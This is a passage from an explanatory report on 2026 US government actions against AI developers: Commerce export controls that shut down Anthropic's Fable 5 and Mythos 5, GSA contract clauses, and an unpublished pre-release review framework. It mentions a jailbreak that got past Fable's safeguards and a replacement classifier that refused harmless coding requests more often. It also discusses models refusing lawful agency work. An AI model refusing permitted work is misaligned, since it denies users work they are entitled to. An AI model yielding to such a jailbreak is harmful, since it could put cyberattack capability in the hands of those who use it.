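Lutnick required "an individually-validated license" before any export or transfer of the models, according to a copy of the letter quoted by News Times (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The requirement would last until BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, sent another letter, as HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*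 (2026) explains.

Lutnick had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans. The company did so because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Reddie notes that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

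### The release in two steps

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The exemption covered organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

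The version with fewer safeguards came back first, while Fable 5 remained blocked. That order makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the model. They could vet a list of organisations that run critical infrastructure, but not hundreds of millions of people.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 resumed the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also rejected harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

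In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that had challenged the original order on behalf of a customer, objects that he set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

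### How export controls work inside the United States

BIS controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter usually begins by checking whether the item is on BIS's control list, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, and whether that entry requires a licence for the destination. The exporter must also consider who will use the item and for what. A manufacturer might be free to ship an ordinary pump to a water company but need a licence to send the same pump to a chemical weapons plant.

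BIS can add to these rules by sending a single company an is-informed letter, which requires it to get a licence for a given export. The letter takes effect immediately, and BIS does not publish it. ECRA also lets BIS change its general rules without first asking for public comments, as BIS notes in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

Speed and secrecy help when a foreign buyer might otherwise stock up before a restriction begins. BIS has regularly used is-informed letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and has often followed them with public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia received such letters in 2025. Lutnick used the same kind of letter to restrict all foreign nationals rather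 than particular customers.

His order could apply inside the United States because of the rule on deemed exports. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country, the EAR treat this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule exists because an engineer who studies a secret chip design in Texas can take the knowledge home without carrying anything through customs. American citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so under the order a French engineer could have kept using Fable 5 with a green card but not with a work visa.

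### The two provisions that Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied partly on 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a section of the EAR about military intelligence. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern a factual basis. An intelligence service that got past Fable's safeguards could have used it to look for flaws in American software.

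A worldwide restriction is harder to justify with a provision about a few countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the citation odd and notes that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The government could reply that an online service has no shipping address, so a Russian officer can open an account that appears to belong to someone in Lisbon. That is a reasonable argument for restricting accounts whose owners Anthropic could not identify, but a poor one for restricting its own foreign employees, whose identities it knew.

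The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of ECRA itself and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The provision suits a new AI capability better than a rule about military intelligence does, and does not depend on a list of countries. But Congress also provided for consultation between departments and public notice when the government identifies such technologies. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process.

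Both provisions also apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers of a controlled item, and it is doubtful that letting somebody use a chatbot is any of these.

### What Anthropic was supposed to have exported

People used Fable 5 by sending prompts to a server and getting answers back, without receiving a copy of the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control: the model's weights, the dangerous content it could produce, and any access to the running model.

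The difference matters for three people who would all have lost access to Fable 5 under the order. The first is a foreign engineer without a green card who works on the model's weights at Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. The second is a Canadian developer in Toronto who builds software with the model. The third is a foreign student in Boston, also without a green card, who uses the chatbot for coursework.

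| Is there an export to this person? | If the weights are the item | If particular outputs are the item | If access itself counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at Anthropic | Probably | Only if the model gives him controlled information | Yes |
| Developer in Toronto | No | Only if the model gives her controlled information | Yes |
| Student in Boston | No | Only if the model gives him controlled information | Yes |

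The weights are the easiest part of the model to fit into export law. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy of the model, so giving the engineer access to them is much like giving him a blueprint. That access is probably a release of technology, according to *Harvard Law Review*, and Rozenshtein calls the weights the "cleanest fit".

Even so, Anthropic would have had some arguments. ECRA defines technology as information "necessary" for developing, producing or using another item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify that item. Anthropic could also have compared the weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read. The EAR do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

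A control on the weights would not have affected the developer or the student, because neither ever receives the weights. Fable 5 could have stayed online. The control would mainly have locked foreign researchers out of Anthropic's own systems. Rozenshtein warned that these researchers included some of the people the company needed to fix the safeguards.

The outputs are closer to what worried the government. Suppose the developer in Toronto asks for a program that breaks into a hospital's network, and the model writes it. Anthropic has arguably sent technology to Canada, because the EAR cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks and the answer helps her develop such software. Giving the same program to the student in Boston is arguably a deemed export.

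But this theory does not cover an essay plan or a bug fix in a payroll program, so it can't justify cutting off everybody who might ask for one. Lutnick's letter also named the models, not any kind of output. He would have had to defend the ban as a precaution, arguing that the safeguards were too weak to stop dangerous answers, which Anthropic disputed. BIS has also said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, and an answer that the model has not yet written provides at most potential access.

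Only the theory that access itself is an export covers all three people in their everyday work. Lutnick needed this theory to justify the order as he wrote it, but BIS had taken the opposite position for years. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said using software on a remote server is not an export if the provider does not hand over the underlying technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June. In January, the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control law, which suggests House members thought existing law did not cover it.

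The government's best reply is that a user can take away some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. This is done through distillation, in which somebody sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. *Harvard Law Review* answers that the EAR don't treat the release of object code inside the country as a deemed export, even though engineers can, with a lot of work, partly reconstruct source code from it. Distillation also requires far more queries than a student's coursework, so it would be a better reason to limit or investigate very heavy users than to ban every foreigner.

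The student would probably have been the hardest person for the government to cover. Answers sent to the developer cross a border, so officials could argue that Anthropic was sending something abroad. Nothing sent to the student leaves the country, so the government has to show that Anthropic released technology or source code to him.

*Harvard Law Review* also suggests that Anthropic could have used an exception in the EAR for widely disseminated software. Huge numbers of people could use Fable 5, but none of them could copy it, so the exception would apply only if letting people use a model counts as disseminating it. That would have been awkward for the company to argue, because letting people use the model would then start to look like a release too.

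### The security explanation

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the administration's account on X on Saturday 13 June. He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable's safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), he said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

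Sacks described the possible result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. He wrote that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and would lift the restriction once the company had fixed the flaw, so "the ball is in Anthropic's court" (quoted in Tom's Hardware). He also denied that the Pentagon dispute was the reason for the restriction. Reece (2026), a blogger, thought that mutual mistrust must still have influenced the decision.

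Some of what happened supports Sacks. Anthropic had warned about Mythos's hacking abilities and kept it from the public, so officials did not invent the danger. They lifted the restriction soon after the company improved its safeguards. On 26 June OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners, at the government's request. The administration would have had little reason to slow down OpenAI if its only aim had been to hurt Anthropic.

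### The view that the government singled out Anthropic

Anthropic's main objection was that Amazon's findings were not unusual. Anthropic repeated the tests and found that its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. A Chinese intelligence service could therefore have used a Chinese model to find these particular flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

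The government nevertheless reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, according to Rozenshtein. It had also tested Fable 5 before launch and approved its release, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters. In mid-June, Hegseth celebrated the export controls by boasting that he had kicked Anthropic out of the Pentagon "forever".

Anthropic's tests are strong evidence that Amazon's examples were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless. An attacker might have developed it further, and the model behind Fable's safeguards was more capable than the ones in the comparison. Anthropic said it had found no such danger, but officials had little time on 12 June to check this. A pause of a few days while experts examined the report would have been easy to defend.

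The way officials handled the request is harder to defend. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the company had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. If that is right, Amodei's refusal looks less indifferent to a known danger than Sacks suggested. Officials also gave different accounts of what would end the restriction. Sacks said Anthropic had to fix the jailbreak. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which Anthropic could not do.

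A retaliation claim over this letter would probably have been weaker than the one Anthropic won in San Francisco. Trump and Hegseth had put their insults in the February orders, whereas Lutnick gave a security reason connected with the product. Hegseth's delight is weak evidence of why a different department acted. Amodei had also argued in an essay that month that the government should be able to block models that outside testers found unacceptably risky, although he wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic would have had trouble showing that officials were punishing him for the essay, though they would also have had trouble presenting their order as the process he proposed.

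OpenAI agreed to a limited release before launch, so its treatment does not show whether the government singled out Anthropic. Answering that would require knowing how the government treated a company on good terms with the White House that had already released a model and refused to withdraw it.

### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, answered questions about the letter on 14 July at a hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026). According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter.

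A company asking to make one sale may therefore face more scrutiny inside the government than BIS faces when it closes the whole foreign market to that company. The difference makes sense for an urgent letter about a single suspicious shipment, which is how BIS has usually used the power, but less sense for a worldwide order. Kessler was also describing is-informed letters in general, so his answer does not fully cover the separate process Congress set for identifying emerging technologies.

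Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about a report that Jassy had raised the alarm with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny it. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When she asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department.

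Kessler did not say what CAISI had concluded by 12 June. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers later tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The case for an emergency order was weak if the researchers already thought so by then, but the order might have been a reasonable mistake if they changed their minds after two weeks of testing.

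Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that set up voluntary government testing of new models before release. Kessler was clearer about the future, saying companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not take part. A developer could fairly take this as a warning that declining the testing might lead to an export control letter.

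### The lawsuit by Legion LegalTech

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech sued the government in the federal district court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). The San Jose company makes drafting and case management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a company that lost weeks in such a fast-moving industry could not make up the lost time.

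Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond what ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some sanctions. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

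The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case once it had access again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had always been about whether an agency could shut down commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The dismissal left that question open. Legion might have argued that the court could still decide the case because Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls, but a small company had little reason to pay to argue this once its software was working again.

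### Why Anthropic did not sue

Anthropic had sued over the supply chain designations within days, but it negotiated over the export controls. Its first statement called the order a "misunderstanding", and when Legion sued, Anthropic pointed reporters to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership". HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm that advises AI businesses, concluded that cooperating may get a company a faster and better result than suing.

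That is plausible here. The Pentagon had wanted Anthropic to give up two principles, but Commerce wanted a technical fix that the company could make. Judge Lin had taken 17 days to grant an injunction in March, about as long as these negotiations took, and the D.C. Circuit had since refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion. A lawsuit might have kept Fable 5 offline for longer while the company was preparing to go public. Anthropic would have risked criminal penalties if it had disobeyed the order while a court reviewed it. The company also says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a fair legal process, so it had less reason to challenge the power itself than how officials had used it.

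The company prepared for another order by changing its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about users' citizenship and nationality. If it can identify which users are American, it may be able to keep a restricted model online for them. That would reduce the damage from a second order, but it might make officials more willing to issue one, since fewer American customers would complain.

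### The rules since June

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since issued a major rule on remote access, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It concerns chips and computing power, not the use of AI models. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, wherever it is, if they know that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. BIS made this a condition on exporting or transferring the chips and did not declare that using a computer remotely is itself an export, so the rule gives little support to the theory behind the June letter.

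The rule also removed the control list's entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Biden administration had created that entry in January 2025, and the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the entry. BIS can still send another letter about a model, because an is-informed letter can cover an item that has no entry of its own.

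BIS published the November rule with a numerical threshold for computing power and gave the public 60 days to comment, although the rule was already in force. BIS could do something similar for models. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that worry it and put models with those features into a temporary control-list category that would apply to every developer. The November rule contains no such category.

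## Contract terms and pre-release review that companies are pressed to accept

A company can legally refuse a contract clause or a request to delay a product. In 2026 the Trump administration asked frontier AI developers that sell to the government to allow every lawful use of their models, and it asked developers of the most capable models to let officials test them before release. Anthropic's experience has made both requests harder to refuse. Hegseth excluded the company after it turned down a clause, and Lutnick's June letter showed how quickly the government could take a new model off the market.

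### The proposed clause for civilian agencies

Hegseth's January instruction to seek any-lawful-use terms applied only to the Pentagon. On 6 March, a week after Trump banned Anthropic from federal work, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a similar term for its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies across the government buy from. The law firm Venable (2026) quotes the draft as seeking an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use a contractor's AI system for any lawful government purpose. The clause would also have overridden the contractor's terms of service, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

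The draft also barred an AI system from refusing to produce an answer because of the contractor's or developer's discretionary policies, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. A developer can agree to new permitted uses by signing a document, but to meet this requirement it might have had to supply a version of its model without many of the refusals it had trained in. Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention show why a civilian agency might want such a version.

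*GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, a note to contractors from the law firm Burr & Forman, treats the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic as background to the clause. But the draft is dated February 2026, so GSA was probably working on it before the ban.

Contractors objected strongly, and on 17 June GSA published a revised draft without the any-lawful-use licence. Pullin and colleagues compared the two:

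| | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| What the government may use the model for | Any lawful government purpose | The work defined in the contract, using commercially available features |
| Refusals based on the developer's policies | Forbidden | Ban removed |
| Foreign AI components | Forbidden | Allowed if incidental and free of foreign control risk, but contractors must "maximize the use of" American models |
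| Freedom from ideological bias | Contractor must make "commercial efforts" to ensure it | Contractor must ensure it |
| Contracts covered | Multiple Award Schedule | All GSA-administered contracts in which a large language model processes government data |

A developer with usage restrictions like Anthropic's could probably accept the June version of the licence, since it requires the developer to provide only what it already sells to everybody. GSA's retreat weakens the argument that the government as a whole needs any-lawful-use terms. It is weaker evidence about the Pentagon's needs, because an agency that uses a chatbot for work such as summarising grant applications is unlikely to run into a ban on autonomous weapons.

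The June draft could affect developers that have no federal contract. A consultancy that uses someone else's model to prepare a report for an agency would have to ensure that the model's developer meets the clause's requirements. Pullin and colleagues point out that the developer may not even know its model is supporting federal work. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but told GSA that these obligations were unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It also asked GSA to phase in the clause.

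The clause was still a proposal when the comment period closed on 3 August. GSA has indicated that it may adopt the clause through formal rulemaking, a deviation from its existing purchasing rules, or both, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). Pullin and colleagues expected GSA to add it to existing Schedule contracts through a mass modification, so some companies would have to decide partway through a contract whether to accept it.

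### The order on "woke AI"

The ideological bias requirement comes from *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order Trump signed in July 2025. It requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". A model must be truthful and historically accurate, and it must be politically neutral, meaning its developer has not deliberately built partisan or ideological judgments into its answers. If a vendor breaks these terms and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

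Trump presented this as a buyer's decision. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market but should not itself buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. An agency that uses a model to advise people about benefits has good reason to want answers without a political slant. But developers usually train one model and sell it to everyone, so a term in a federal contract could change what private customers get. A developer can avoid this by giving the government a separately configured version, at some extra cost.

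Developers would find it hard to predict which answers break the rule. Suppose a Labor Department analyst asks a model about tariffs, and it replies that most economists think tariffs raise consumer prices. The developer would call this an accurate report of expert opinion, but an official who supports tariffs might call it dogma. GSA's March draft gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of what it meant. The June draft dropped the example and prohibits manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogma" in general.

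Under the June draft, the government could test a contractor's model without warning and would not have to disclose its questions or scoring method beforehand. It would have to reveal them only if it cited bias as the reason for acting against the contractor. Keeping the questions secret makes sense because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass, but it would also let an official who disliked a company keep asking questions until the model gave a bad answer. The draft does offer contractors some protection. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the agency must give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before it terminates a contract for cause. The agency must also cap the removal costs in advance.

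Pullin and colleagues advise contractors to record the government questions that their models refuse to answer. The March ban on refusals has been removed, but an official could still cite a refusal on a politically sensitive subject as evidence of bias.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted from the Pentagon

Anthropic's competitors agreed to the Pentagon's term. xAI did so in February for classified work, without announcing any exceptions.

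Within hours of Trump's ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement, which lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. The agreement also addresses the two subjects Anthropic had fought over. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added that the Pentagon would not intentionally use them for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also kept some practical control by running the models in the cloud rather than on military devices, operating its own safety systems, and involving staff with security clearances.

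Google signed an agreement for classified work in April. According to The Information, the agreement allows the government to use the AI system for any lawful purpose, and states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

These limits mostly repeat rules the Pentagon must already follow. If the Pentagon rewrote its policy on human control of weapons, OpenAI's restriction would change too, whereas Anthropic wanted a limit that would stay in place. Amodei objected that the law permits too much surveillance, and a clause that forbids only unlawful surveillance doesn't address that.

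Both sides can cite the agreements in arguing over whether the Pentagon retaliated. Anthropic can point out that the Pentagon was willing to write the same two concerns into a competitor's contract on the day it punished Anthropic for raising them. The government can reply that it offered both companies the same deal, and that OpenAI accepted the term and Anthropic did not. The government's reply is stronger if the limits in OpenAI's contract only restate the law. If they restrict lawful uses, as OpenAI has suggested, the government will have a harder time explaining why Anthropic's refusal made it a security risk.

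### From a refused term to an exclusion

Before 2026, a company that refused a contract clause could expect to lose little more than the contract, because the ordinary debarment rules do not list refusal as a ground for exclusion. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling gave the government another way to exclude such a company, holding that a supplier can create a supply chain risk by openly refusing to allow a use of its product.

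An official would begin by asking the developer to accept a contract term allowing any lawful use of its model. If the developer refuses, and its model blocks some of those uses, the official can cite the refusal as evidence that the company will "deny" the agency a use. If the agency's written national security findings under section 4713 are upheld, the developer's exclusion also covers other contractors' work for the agency, so the developer loses business from companies that never asked it for the term.

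Other agency heads have the same power, but many would struggle to use it. The Interior Department, for example, would have difficulty arguing that national security depends on a chatbot that answers questions about camping permits. The Department of Energy would have a much easier time because it looks after nuclear weapons.

Signing the term does not fully protect a developer either. The D.C. Circuit's majority relied partly on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, and OpenAI and Google also train their models to refuse some requests. An agency could make a similar argument about a developer that had signed every term but whose model kept refusing requests. The agency would have less reason to do so, because a developer that has agreed to all lawful uses can be expected to fix such refusals. All of this depends on whether the ruling stands after Anthropic's request for a rehearing.

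### Executive Order 14409

The administration's second request applies to developers whether or not they sell to the government. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the order as a scaled-back version of one Trump was due to sign on 21 May. He rejected that draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns.

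The government was already testing some models by agreement. In May the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The June order set a timetable for this testing and made the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models matter most.

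The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) uses the term "covered frontier models" for models whose hacking abilities are above a certain threshold. Agencies measure these abilities with a classified test, and the NSA's director decides whether a model is covered. A developer can ask for this decision while the model is in development. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

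The delay is meant to give defenders a head start. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs a power station, the operator can use it to find and fix them before criminals get access to the model. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the public may wait much longer than 30 days, because general release normally comes after the partners' early access. The order does not specify how long that early access should last.

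Trump also wrote that nothing in this section of the order authorises a mandatory requirement for "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models. Officials therefore cannot cite the order as their authority to require a licence, but they could still block a model using powers that Congress gave them elsewhere, which another section of the order expressly preserves. Lutnick relied on export control law ten days later, so he did not contradict the order's wording, but he made its promise look less reassuring.

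Just Security argued that the administration could not have lawfully created a mandatory system because it had cited no statute authorizing one, and that courts would immediately block any attempt without plausible statutory backing. Lutnick did cite statutes, and his letter kept Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks without a court ruling on it.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the first developer to delay a launch at the government's request after the order. Two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity policy and the other of science policy, wanted its next model, GPT-5.6, to go only to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never made such a request to an American AI company before a launch.

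On 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic had switched off Fable 5, OpenAI released its own model to a small group. Quartz (2026) reported that the group had 20 partners and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI described the process as sharing names and receiving feedback.

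The security concern was plausible. OpenAI said the model had improved most in cybersecurity, particularly in finding and exploiting software flaws, but had not reached the "critical" level in the company's safety framework. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one.

OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step and said it should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. Altman announced the preview on social media as "bad news". CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that had assessed Fable 5, tested the model further while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios reported that the company then announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

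OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and nobody had ordered it to cooperate. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI had certainly noticed what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. It very likely had, but that does not prove it cooperated out of fear. OpenAI also wanted to influence the rules officials were writing and to avoid a launch that led to a wave of hacking, and either was reason enough to accept a two-week delay.

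### The framework that nobody published

The White House finished the detailed framework in early August. It went over the document with selected companies at a meeting on 4 August, and those present agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). The White House did not publish the framework. An official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the administration would not "broadcast" something to everyone merely because it was unclassified. The framework was still unpublished by mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic matters that remained unclear, such as which models it covers and whether developers may share models with foreign governments.

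Axios learned some of the framework's contents from people briefed on the meetings. It covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the government would take part, so a developer could not hold any single office responsible for a decision. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

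The framework leaves out open models, even though early review would be most valuable for security with those models. A developer can improve the safeguards on a closed model after launch but cannot take back open weights that people have already downloaded. The framework also can't reach Chinese developers, who have no reason to cooperate. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it was "never going to be the right tool" for leading Chinese open models such as Kimi K3.

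The government has a good reason to keep the hacking test secret. If it published the test, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services would learn which abilities worry the NSA most. Neither risk explains why the government would hide how long each stage lasts, who makes the decision or how a company can object.

Secrecy also helps the largest companies, because a small developer planning next year's model has to guess whether it will face a review that OpenAI and Google already understand. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

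### What a developer risks by declining

On paper, a developer that declines the review risks nothing. The order contains no penalty, and a developer can simply release its model.

Kessler gave a different impression at the July hearing. Representative Ami Bera praised Anthropic's cooperation but asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, and Kessler replied that there were "tools" BIS could use, S&P Global reported. He didn't say which ones, though another export control letter was the obvious one.

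Kessler tied the tools to whether a company followed the voluntary path, but a company could decline the review and still release a harmless model. He may only have meant that BIS would act if a company released a dangerous model without a review, which would be an ordinary use of a security power. If BIS restricted a model because its developer had declined the review, without evidence that the model was dangerous, it would have trouble defending the decision in court.

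A developer might comply with such a letter even if its legal basis is weak. Commerce's claim that letting foreigners use a chatbot counts as an export is doubtful, but Anthropic still took both models offline within hours and chose to negotiate. A developer that expects a letter to stop its sales for several weeks will probably prefer to privately give the government 30 days for pre-release review, even if it would eventually win a lawsuit.

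Anthropic's case also shows that taking part in pre-release review isn't enough to protect a company from government action. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic gave the government a preview of Fable 5 before the launch but still received the letter. The preview came before the detailed framework existed, so a developer that completes the full process now might be treated better. The order doesn't guarantee that, however, and it doesn't bar BIS from restricting a model that has passed the review.

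Some of the pressure is milder. The law firm Steptoe suggests that companies taking part may face less scrutiny from regulators or sell to the government more quickly. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Such rewards are a normal way to encourage cooperation, but a company that declines and then loses a contract can't easily tell whether it lost because it declined.

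No developer is publicly known to have refused the review outright and released a covered model anyway. Meta came closest, but it was late to reach an agreement and did not reject one. In late June the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI and Google had done (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

### Sensible precaution or unofficial licensing

Even people who distrust this administration have reasons to support giving the government a first look at dangerous models. Developers say their newest models can find flaws that human experts have missed, and a developer racing its competitors has a strong reason to call its safeguards good enough. Officials may also know about attacks or weaknesses unknown to the company. The Center for American Progress, one of the framework's harshest critics, concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may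 have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The case for any-lawful-use terms is different because it rests on a buyer's freedom to set its terms. That argument works as long as a company that refuses loses only the contract. It is much weaker when refusing can also lead to a formal finding that the company endangers national security.

Critics from several political directions think the review already works as a licence. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, calls it a "de facto involuntary" preapproval system and cites Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. Roytburg and Nolan quote Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, as arguing that the United States has an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules". The Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 cases show officials deciding when the public could use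 a model, but they are less conclusive about the framework itself, which did not exist until August. Outsiders generally can't tell how officials have handled later releases.

An official could ask a company for something unrelated to security. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, first for the public good and later to restrict speech. The Center for American Progress imagines officials approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic National Committee. No evidence has emerged that anyone has done either, but competitors and voters would be unlikely to find out under an unpublished framework.

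A formal licensing law would in some ways protect developers more than the voluntary arrangement does. An agency that refuses a licence normally has to give reasons, and the company can ask a judge to review them. Under the order, an official who wants a launch delayed only has to ask. If the developer agrees, there may be no final decision for a court to set aside, and the order states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

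## Other powers the executive could turn on an AI company

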